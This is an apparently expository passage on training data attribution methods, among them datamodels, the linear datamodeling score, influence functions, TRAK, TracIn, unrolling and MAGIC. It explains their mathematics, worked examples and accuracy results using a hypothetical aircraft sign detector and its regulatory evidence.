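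Here $m$ is the number of subsets, $f(S_j)$ is the query after training on subset $S_j$, and $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ is a list with a 1 for each example in the subset and a 0 for each one left out. The product $\beta \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ adds up the regression weights of the examples present, which are different from the training weights $w$. The last term penalises large regression weights and sets many to zero, on the assumption that most examples hardly matter to any one prediction. Regression on 300,000 models without this penalty gave worse predictions than regression on 10,000 models with it.

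When each subset contains half the data and there is no penalty, the weight of image 212 is essentially the query's average value over models trained on that image, minus its average value over models trained without it.

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 50,000 of which are for training. They trained 300,000 networks on subsets containing half of the training photographs and 1.5 million on subsets containing a tenth. The same networks are used for every query, so additional test pictures require little extra computation. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls datamodels an "oracle" of sorts, because they predict the results of retraining well but often require too much computation.

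The share $\alpha$ affects which relationships the regression can find. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a plane against a blue sky. If each subset contains nearly all the data, it will include many similar planes, so the output hardly varies and no single image gets much weight. Smaller subsets sometimes miss most of the group, and the regression spreads the group's effect over its members. For an unusual picture that depends on a handful of training images, large subsets work better. An applicant that wanted to use such weights as evidence should fix $\alpha$ in advance, since changing it could change which images rank highest.

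### Variation between training runs

So far $f(w)$ has been a single number. In practice, two training runs on the same images produce different detectors, because training starts from random parameters and processes the images in a random order. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) examined the two causes separately and found that the starting parameters accounted for more of the variation in attribution estimates than the image order did.

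Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of a prediction $\hat f(w)$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)]$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second part is the variation between runs, which no method can trace to the data because every run uses the same data.

One response is to define the effect of image 212 as the change in the average over many runs. Suppose leaving it out changes the average loss by 0.01, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $R$ runs that include the image and $R$ that omit it, the standard error of the difference is $0.05\sqrt{2/R}$, which falls to half the size of the effect when $R = 200$. Measuring all 275 images this way would take $276 \times 200 = 55{,}200$ trainings, 200 on the full set and 200 without each image.

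Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 CIFAR-10 networks a day on one machine with eight GPUs. If the sign detector trained as fast, all the retraining would take less than two days. Kowal and colleagues consider leave-one-out retraining to take too much compute to be practical even for small models, but their experiments use language models with billions of parameters.

Averaging over retrained models can also hide an example's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distribution of the query with and without an example, using changes in the mean, the variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, leaving out one point moved the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more with each other.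 In a sign detector, an image with this kind of effect might be what makes training give consistent results, but a score based on the mean would rank it low.

The alternative is to fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that each set of weights on the training images gives exactly one model. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. It suits an accident investigation, which concerns the particular detector that was on the aircraft. The reproducible training that EASA asks for under LM-07 would help. To remove image 212, the investigator gives it a weight of 0 but keeps its place in the batch, so the other images stay in the same order. Deleting the file and rerunning the program might change that order, and the result would then mix the effect of the new order with the effect of removing the image.

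However, the answer may hold only for those random choices. Without image 212, the detector might read the foggy sign correctly from one set of starting parameters and still misread it from another. The average is more useful to a company that plans to correct the label and train a new detector with new random choices.

### The linear datamodeling score

Most attribution methods estimate these effects without retraining, so their users need a way to check the estimates. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the standard test. It takes six steps:

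1. Choose a query and calculate an attribution score $\tau_i$ for every training example, where a positive score means that including the example raises the query.
2. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ of the training set, each with the same share $\alpha$ of the examples.
3. Predict the query for each subset by adding up the scores of its members: $g(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$.
4. Train one or more models on each subset and average their values of the query.
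5. Rank the subsets by prediction and by real result, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, and with $d_j$ as the difference between the two ranks of subset $S_j$, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}.$$

6. Repeat for many queries and average the results.

An LDS of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than chance. Park and colleagues found 100 to 500 models sufficient. Like nearly all attribution methods, the third step assumes that effects add up. Heo and colleagues point out that additivity comes from the methods' approximations and is not a property of retraining. Even exact leave-one-out effects can therefore have an LDS below 1.

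If the leave-one-out effects of the three points, with their signs reversed, are used as scores, they correctly predict the order of the fits to the three two-point subsets, so the LDS is 1. The Shapley values also have an LDS of 1, although their signs differ from those of the first scores for two of the three points. This can happen with any data because the subsets are all the same size, so adding a constant to every score changes every prediction by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Doubling every score also preserves the ranking. A high LDS therefore cannot establish whether image 212 helped or harmed the detector, or by how much, and an engineer would need to know both before treating the image's score as a link.

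The size of the subsets also matters. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) defines the LDS by the share of examples removed, which is equivalent to defining it by the share $\alpha$ that remains. Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% at random in their main tests, whereas the largest set of CIFAR-10 datamodels came from subsets with 90% removed. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other, and neither tests the removal of a single chosen image.

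Variation between runs also lowers the LDS, even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measure it with a ratio $\lambda$. This is the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. Its median over queries was 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model. With $R$ runs per subset, the ordinary correlation $\rho$ shrinks to

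$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

and the rank correlation behaves almost identically. At the CIFAR-10 ratio, a method that predicted the average result perfectly would reach only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five, a common choice. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the five-run LDS with two to five times fewer trainings. They also correct for a bias that comes from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, this made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 without the correction.

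## Influence functions and other estimates that avoid retraining

Finding the leave-one-out effects of the sign detector's 275 images takes at least 276 trainings. An influence function estimates all these effects from a single trained model. It gives the rate at which the query changes as an image's weight falls slightly below 1. The effect of removing the image is then estimated by assuming that this rate holds until the weight reaches 0. Influence functions come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning.

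### Deriving the influence function

The derivation starts from an idealised form of training that finds the parameters with the lowest weighted total loss. At that minimum the gradients of the examples cancel out:

$$\sum_j w_j \nabla_\theta \ell(z_j, \theta(w)) = 0.$$

If $w_i$ changes slightly, the parameters move to a new minimum, where the sum must again be zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to $w_i$ therefore gives two terms that cancel. One arises because example $i$ now has a different weight, and the other because the parameters have moved:

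$$\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta) + H \frac{d\theta}{dw_i} = 0, \qquad H = \sum_j w_j \nabla^2_\theta \ell(z_j, \theta).$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian. It contains the second derivatives of the total loss and describes its curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Solving for $d\theta/dw_i$ and applying the chain rule to the query $\phi$ gives the influence function:

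$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_i} = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the estimated leave-one-out effect has the opposite sign:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \nabla_\theta \phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

The factor on the right is the example's gradient, which is close to zero for an image that the detector fits perfectly and large for a mislabelled image that it cannot fit. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a movement of the parameters that is small in directions where the loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal. The query gradient on the left measures how much the movement changes the query.

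The Hessian affects the sign of the scores as well as their size. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and calculated the scores without the Hessian. Every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, and every image with the other label appeared harmful. When they included the Hessian, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image. An engineer who left it out would therefore never find a harmful picture of a red sign when the test picture also showed a red sign.

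The derivation requires a loss that is twice differentiable and has a single minimum, with positive curvature in every direction. It also requires training to have reached that minimum, because otherwise the gradients do not cancel. The change in weight must be small enough that the rate stays nearly constant.

### The three-point regression again

The fit to (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) satisfies all the assumptions except the last. The query is the slope $\theta$, so its gradient is 1. Each point has the gradient $2x_i(\theta x_i - y_i)$ and adds $2x_i^2$ to the Hessian, so $H = 2 + 8 + 18 = 28$. Dividing each gradient at $\theta = 23/14$ by 28 gives the estimates.

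| Point removed | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.286 | +0.046 | +0.049 | 0.07 |
| (2,2) | 5.143 | +0.184 | +0.257 | 0.29 |
| (3,6) | −6.429 | −0.230 | −0.643 | 0.64 |

The estimate for (1,1) is nearly right, but the one for (3,6) is only about a third of the true effect because that point has high leverage, which in this example means it supplies a large share of the total curvature. It supplies 18 of the 28, so removing it leaves a curvature of only 10, and the slope changes much more than the formula estimates. Dividing −6.429 by 10 instead of 28 gives the exact effect, −0.643.

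The formula works well for small changes. Lowering the weight of (3,6) from 1 to 0.9 reduces the slope by 0.025, and the estimate is 0.023. At a weight of 0.5, the true reduction is 0.169 and the estimate is 0.115. Most of the error builds up as the weight approaches zero.

An estimate for a group can be badly wrong even when each example in the group has low leverage. In the earlier example with ten copies of (3,6), each copy has a leverage of only 0.09, and the formula gives nearly the right estimate for removing one. But the ten estimates add up to a drop of 0.050, while the true drop from removing all ten is 0.947. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, address this problem by adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the rate itself changes. For the single point (3,6), the next term of the Taylor series would improve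 the estimate from −0.230 to −0.377, still far from the true value of −0.643.

Correcting a label can be easier to predict than removing an example. Koh and Liang estimate the effect of replacing $z_i$ with a corrected version $z_i'$ by taking the difference between their gradients:

$$-\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i', \theta) - \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta)\big).$$

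If (3,6) is a recording error for (3,3), the gradient is −6.429 for the recorded point and 11.571 for the corrected one. The difference is 18, so the estimated change in the slope is −18/28 = −0.643. This estimate is exact because the correction leaves every $x_i$, and therefore the curvature, unchanged. It is exact only for this kind of regression. In a neural network, a different label would usually change the curvature too, but a company that plans to correct image 212 should still estimate the effect of the correction directly instead of using the score for removal.

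### Curvature approximations for large networks

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. The CIFAR-10 network in Chen and colleagues' experiments has 10 million parameters, so its Hessian would have $10^{14}$ entries and take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid storing the full matrix. For each query, they calculate the product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\phi$ once and then multiply the result by the gradient of every training example. One query on the sign detector would need one inverse-Hessian calculation instead of 275.

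They obtain the product from a series. If $v$ is the query gradient, and the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1, then

$$H^{-1}v = v + (I - H)v + (I - H)^2 v + \cdots$$

Each term requires only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes about as long to calculate as a gradient. Koh and Liang also replace the full Hessian at each step with the Hessian for one randomly chosen example. For 55,000 images of handwritten digits, they used 5,000 steps and averaged ten repetitions.

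Neural networks also violate the assumptions of the derivation in two ways, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) describe in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Many different sets of parameters may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before it converges, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

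The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its parameters near their current values, so it never has negative curvature. The damping term adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, and its size affects the scores. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse multiplies a gradient by 1,000 without damping but only by about 91 when $\lambda = 0.01$. An applicant should therefore fix $\lambda$ in advance, as with the share $\alpha$ in datamodels.

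This remedy also changes what the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a small adjustment to the finished network. The adjustment raises or lowers the loss on one example, with penalties for changing the network's outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. This is a reasonable definition of influence, but it doesn't involve retraining, so an applicant who presented image 212's score as the effect of training without that image would need separate evidence that the two agree.

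Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC builds on K-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent, so that each has its own block of curvature. K-FAC approximates each block with two much smaller matrices, one that records how the layer's inputs vary together and one that does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have $10^{12}$ entries, whereas the two small matrices have 2 million in total. EK-FAC keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one separately. For a square layer, it stores about three times as many numbers as the layer has parameters.

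Developers need to fit EK-FAC only once per model. For language models, most of the remaining work is calculating gradients for the training data, and a full search takes as much computation as the original training. To reduce this, Grosse and colleagues tried searching only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which could miss influential passages that use different words. They also tried compressing the query gradients so that hundreds could fit in memory and share one pass through the training data. With 275 images, a company could simply calculate every gradient.

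### Random projection

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, makes the curvature matrix smaller by compressing the gradients first. Its inputs are the training data and several trained models, and its output is a score for every pair of training example and query. It has five steps:

1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. Each example is then represented by the gradient of the output for that example, and the network becomes a logistic regression, a simple classifier that works on these gradients.
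2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from millions of numbers to $k$ numbers. With high probability, this nearly preserves the inner products between gradients.
3. Calculate a score for each example from the compressed gradients.
4. Average over several models trained on random subsets of the data. This reduces the variation between runs and deals better with duplicate examples. Checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, can stand in for some of the models.
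5. Set scores close to zero to exactly zero and shrink the rest slightly.

For a single model, with $g_i$ as the compressed gradient of example $i$, $g_q$ as that of the query, and $X$ as the matrix whose rows are the $g_i$, the score is

$$\tau_i = g_q^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} g_i \, (1 - p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer for example $i$, so examples it already classifies confidently get low scores. The matrix $X^\top X$ replaces the Hessian and is only $k \times k$.

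Park and colleagues start from an older formula for logistic regression that also divides by one minus the example's leverage. In the three-point regression, this division would turn −0.230 into −0.643. They leave the division out because it made little difference in their experiments, but it may matter more for a small data set. In the logistic regression, the examples' leverages add up to $k$, so with 275 images and $k = 100$ the average leverage would be 0.36, higher than the leverage of (2,2) in the table. The value of $k$ also cannot exceed 275, because otherwise $X^\top X$ would have no inverse.

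TRAK needs one gradient per model for each training example and each query. With ten models, 275 training images and 150 test images, that is 4,250 gradients. Training the sign detector once takes up to 8,250, so most of the computation goes into training the ten models. Park and colleagues designed TRAK around classification, but the detector's loss also includes the position and size of the box. They write that TRAK can be adapted to any training loss that is a convex function of the model's output, so a company would have to check whether each part of the detector's loss meets that condition.

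### Methods that follow the training run

An influence function looks only at the end of training. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, instead adds up what happened each time training used an example. A training step on image 212 moves the parameters against that image's gradient. If the query is the loss on a test picture, the step lowers it by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. Calculating this for every step would be slow, so the practical version uses a set $C$ of checkpoints:

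$$\text{TracIn}_i = \sum_{c \in C} \eta_c \, \nabla_\theta \phi(\theta_c)^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta_c).$$

A positive score means the image lowered the test loss. The method needs no Hessian, and Garima and colleagues reduce the computation further by using only some of the network's layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. The sign detector was trained with momentum and batches, so its training does not meet this assumption.

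TracIn also ignores what later steps do to an example's contribution. If gradient descent on the total loss continues at a learning rate of 0.01 after the three-point regression has reached its best slope, (3,6) raises the slope by 0.064 at every step and the other two points together lower it by the same amount. The model no longer changes, but if TracIn counts every step, the score of (3,6) grows by 6.4 over 100 steps, ten times the true effect of removing the point. The scores may still rank examples usefully, but their size depends partly on how long training lasts.

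Unrolling corrects for the later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from a formula for the effect of leaving an example out of one batch, at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps. In the notation of the sign detector's training step, it is

$$\frac{\eta_s}{|B|} \, \nabla_\theta \phi(\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta_s),$$

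where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the batch at step $t$. Each factor in the product shows how one later step shrinks, enlarges or redirects the original change. Image 212 appears once in each pass through the data, so its total estimated effect is the sum of up to 30 such terms.

In the regression, every later step multiplies a contribution by $1 - 0.01 \times 28 = 0.72$, so about 4% of it remains after ten steps. The sum over a long run is therefore $0.0643 / 0.28 = 0.230$, the same size as the influence function's estimate. The two methods agree when training has converged. Unrolling also applies when training stopped early, so it is better suited to a detector that trained for at most 30 passes.

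Multiplying full Hessians is infeasible for a large network, so the version that Deng and colleagues study estimates each step's curvature from the gradients in that batch. It works backwards through the training run once and produces a vector for each training example that can be reused for every query. SOURCE, a 2024 method, also approximates how an example's influence passes through later steps.

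The formula has to match the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. Most developers of modern models use AdamW, which stores information about earlier gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. Deng and colleagues found that existing unrolling methods assumed plain gradient descent. Their method, AdamW-influence, also tracks how removing an example would have changed the stored information, and the computing resources it needs still grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The sign detector's momentum is a simpler kind of stored information, but the formula would need to include it too.

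### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates the derivative of the query with respect to every training weight without approximating the curvature. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and applies the chain rule backwards:

1. Calculate how the query depends on the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters, the optimiser's memory and the batch from just before the last step.
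3. Calculate how the weights of the images in that batch affected the query through that step.
4. Calculate how the query depends on the parameters and optimiser memory before the step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier step, back to the start of training, and add up the contributions of each image.

Storing every intermediate state of a large model would take too much memory. MAGIC stores a few and recalculates the others as needed, so the number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on one GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, but their total compute hardly rises with more queries, whereas MAGIC's rises in proportion.

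For a small data set, actual retraining can take less computing than estimation. With fixed random choices, 276 trainings give the exact leave-one-out effects of all the sign detector's images on any number of queries. MAGIC would need the equivalent of three to five trainings to investigate a single misread sign, and 450 to 750 for the 150 test pictures. It takes less computing than retraining only for up to about 55 to 90 queries.

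The derivative is exact, but the predicted effect of removing an image is still a straight-line estimate. MAGIC would also give −0.230 for (3,6) if applied to the three-point regression after convergence. It requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition, so developers may have to modify them. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simple workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and start the attribution from there. But the sign detector trains for only about 630 steps, so this could leave up to half of its training unexplained.

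Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for many queries by combining them. Because differentiation is linear, one backward calculation, or replay, that starts from a weighted sum of several query gradients returns the same weighted sum of their attribution scores. Each query's scores can't be recovered from a sum alone, so they add a forward calculation through the run, which measures how closely each query's scores align with the combined ones. They then estimate each query's scores as the best mixture of the combined scores computed so far.

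MAGE and SPELL are two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE follows the main directions in which the query gradients vary and is designed to reproduce the full table of scores, so queries with large scores matter most. SPELL gives each query roughly equal importance and is designed to achieve a high LDS. In the reported tests, both methods used 50 or 100 replays to cover 500 queries. Both lose any part of a query's scores that lies outside the measured combinations. A company might therefore use such a sketch to survey its whole test set but run a separate replay for a serious failure.

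### Software and record-keeping

Recent software has made several of these methods practical for very large models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran gradient comparison, K-FAC and EK-FAC on language models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs. On average it processed examples 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Each of these runs covered 512 training passages, so the results show that the methods can handle large models, but not that searching a language model's entire training data would take little compute.

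Part of the speed comes from how the library can store gradients. A layer's gradient is the product of its inputs and the gradients at its outputs, and the library can store these two factors instead of the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a passage of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the factors take up a quarter of the space the full gradient would, and the scores stay the same. The library can also record gradients during training without changes to the developer's training code, which would suit a company that wants to collect evidence while it trains.

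The methods differ in what an applicant would have to keep:

| Method | Records besides the training data | Exactly repeatable run? | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final parameters | No | One curvature fit, then a pass through the data for each batch of queries |
| TRAK | Several trained models, or checkpoints | No | One gradient per example and query for each model |
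| TracIn | Checkpoints and learning rates | No | One gradient per example and query at each checkpoint |
| AdamW-influence | Parameters, batches, learning rates and optimiser memory at every step | Yes, unless the company saved every step | One backward pass through the run |
| MAGIC | The same as for AdamW-influence | Yes, unless the company saved every step | Three to five trainings per query |
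| MAGE and SPELL | The same as for MAGIC | Yes, unless the company saved every step | One replay and one forward calculation per combination of queries |

EASA's LM-07 already calls for evidence that training is reproducible, but a company could read this as requiring only a detector with similar performance. To replay a run, the company would have to reproduce the same parameters at every step, so it would need to record the starting parameters, the order of the images, any random alterations to them, and the software and hardware versions. Even then, GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. Deng and colleagues found that the resulting errors were small compared with the total error of the attribution methods they studied.

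Saving every step is realistic for a small network. With 10 million parameters at four bytes each, one copy takes 40 megabytes, so 630 steps take about 25 gigabytes, or 50 if the momentum is saved too. Saving every step would also spare investigators from reproducing a training run years later on hardware that may no longer be available. If the company started from a network that someone else had already trained, the records would begin with that network. Chen and colleagues similarly attributed a language model's behaviour only to the 2,048 examples used in the final stage of its training.

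## How accurate attribution scores are on deep networks

Researchers test the accuracy of attribution scores in several ways. Some retrain the network with one example left out at a time, some retrain it on random subsets and calculate a linear datamodeling score (LDS), and some only check whether the top-ranked examples are the kind they expected. A value of 0.5 in one test doesn't mean the same thing as 0.5 in another.

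### Early tests of influence functions

Koh and Liang showed that influence functions predict the results of retraining well for a small image network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. For each network they chose two test images, the ones with the highest and the median loss. They took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, left each one out in turn, and continued training from the finished parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives their Spearman's rank correlations between the predicted and actual changes in loss, for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The networks get deeper from top to bottom. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

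| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

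Attribution scores are clearly less accurate on deeper networks. Their accuracy also depends on the test image, and was usually higher for the image with the highest loss. This helps engineers a little, since they would mostly investigate mistakes.

To find the cause, Basu and colleagues trained very small networks on measurements of iris flowers, where they could calculate the Hessian exactly. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Errors in approximating the Hessian can't explain these drops, so much of the problem lies in the straight-line estimate. Weight decay does not reliably raise the correlation. On CIFAR-10, leaving it out lowered LeNet's correlation from 0.69 to 0.09 but raised ResNet-18's from 0.42 to 0.69.

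Basu and colleagues' largest test used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs. For two test images, the correlations between the influence function's estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable. When the network was trained for two more passes with every image still included, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change large enough to hide the effect of removing one photograph. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about the influence function's accuracy. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images from such large data sets, because removing a group has a larger effect.

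### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five sources of error. They found that practical influence functions in neural networks often match retraining poorly but often approximate the proximal Bregman response function well.

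Retraining without image 212 shows what the detector would do if it had never seen that image. The influence function approximates what the detector would do if someone adjusted it after training to fit the image slightly less closely. Bae and colleagues argue that the effect of such an adjustment is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples.

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by examining training. Influence functions can predict the effect of fine-tuning a model for a limited time on a slightly changed loss, but the predictions become less accurate as fine-tuning continues. Basu and colleagues also trained for only a short time from the finished parameters, which should have favoured influence functions. The low correlations they found for deep networks therefore probably reflect more than a mismatch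 between what influence functions predict and what the experiments measured.

Grosse and colleagues found that their EK-FAC influence estimates for large language models were competitive with those from much slower iterative methods. This is good evidence that EK-FAC calculates the intended quantity well, but much weaker evidence that its estimates predict the effects of retraining.

### Tests on language models

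Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama2 and Mistral, two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices. They tested two influence functions with different approximations of the Hessian, and a comparison of gradients that doesn't use the Hessian. They compared these three estimates with RepSim, which doesn't take training into account and instead finds examples that produce similar internal activations.

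One test used each method to search a mix of harmful and harmless examples for those behind a harmful answer. When 20 of 40 examples were harmful, the three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful one first in 92.5% to 95% of cases on Llama2. When 20 of 250 were harmful, they did so in only 0.1% to 7.3% of cases, below the 8% expected from random choice, while RepSim scored 97.7%. The gradient-based methods also did poorly at finding examples with the same emotion (27% to 33%, against 88.5% for RepSim), but were nearly perfect at finding examples with the same type of arithmetic (98% to 99%).

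"Correct" here means that the top-ranked example belonged to the expected category. This standard is weak for emotions, because an example from another category may have affected the answer. It is stronger for harmful answers. Llama2 complied with 90.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixed data but with only 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples, so the 20 harmful examples as a group clearly caused the change. Leaving out just one of them might still have changed little, since the other 19 would have remained. A low score for each may therefore correctly predict the effect of leave-one-out retraining and still lead an engineer to the wrong examples.

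Li and colleagues offer three explanations. Damping can make the inverse Hessian so simple that the method reduces to comparing gradients. Fine-tuning may also stop before it converges. Third, they argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. They found that fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moved the parameters equally far, yet only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This last argument is the least convincing, because an influence function multiplies the parameters' movement by the query's gradient and so accounts for the direction of that movement as well as its distance.

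In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to decide which data mattered. They trained one GPT-2-type model on a full text collection and another on the same text without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set. To isolate the pattern, they ranked each training sentence by the difference between its scores for a correct test sentence and an incorrect one.

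The best method found up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, it found at most 35%. A keyword search found 100% for reflexives, more than any influence method, but did worse on most other tasks. K-FAC was the most consistent influence method, and comparing gradients without curvature was the weakest.

Many of the "wrong" sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for facts from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Removing the sentences that supported a fact also lowered the models' accuracy on facts by only three to four percentage points, so the models apparently learned from other evidence too. The examples an engineer expects a trace to find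 are therefore not always the ones the network learned from. Mistakes are also harder to spot, because an engineer could accept an irrelevant image as indirect evidence.

### Errors in methods that follow the training run

Deng and colleagues tested whether unrolling does better. They left one example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and measured the change in loss on a validation example. They then correlated these changes with two estimates, one that assumes plain gradient descent and another, AdamW-influence, that matches the optimiser used in training. The table gives the rank correlations for each model at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

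| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
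| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. The formula assumes that each later training step responds linearly to the missing example, which is less accurate for large steps, and the errors build up over the rest of the run. AdamW-influence therefore ranked examples used near the end of training almost perfectly, even at high learning rates, but ranked those used early much less well.

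A company could lower the learning rate to make its scores more accurate, but training would then usually need more steps, which adds back some of the error. The sign detector's learning rate was 0.001, the rate with the worst results in the table. The detector used a different optimiser and network, so the table's figures don't apply to it directly, but they are a reason to test its scores before trusting them.

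Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining. On the two MNIST networks, the ranking of examples by estimated error correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the ranking by actual error. An applicant could use such an estimate to mark scores too uncertain to support a trace link.

### Exact and sketched differentiation

MAGIC avoids the approximations inside the training run and gives much better results. Ilyas and Engstrom trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the images. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. In the same test on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

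The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the task was to predict a single run, whereas TRAK, for example, averages over several models. A method that predicted average effects perfectly could still score badly on a single run, so the score of 0.25 does not measure how well TRAK predicts averages.

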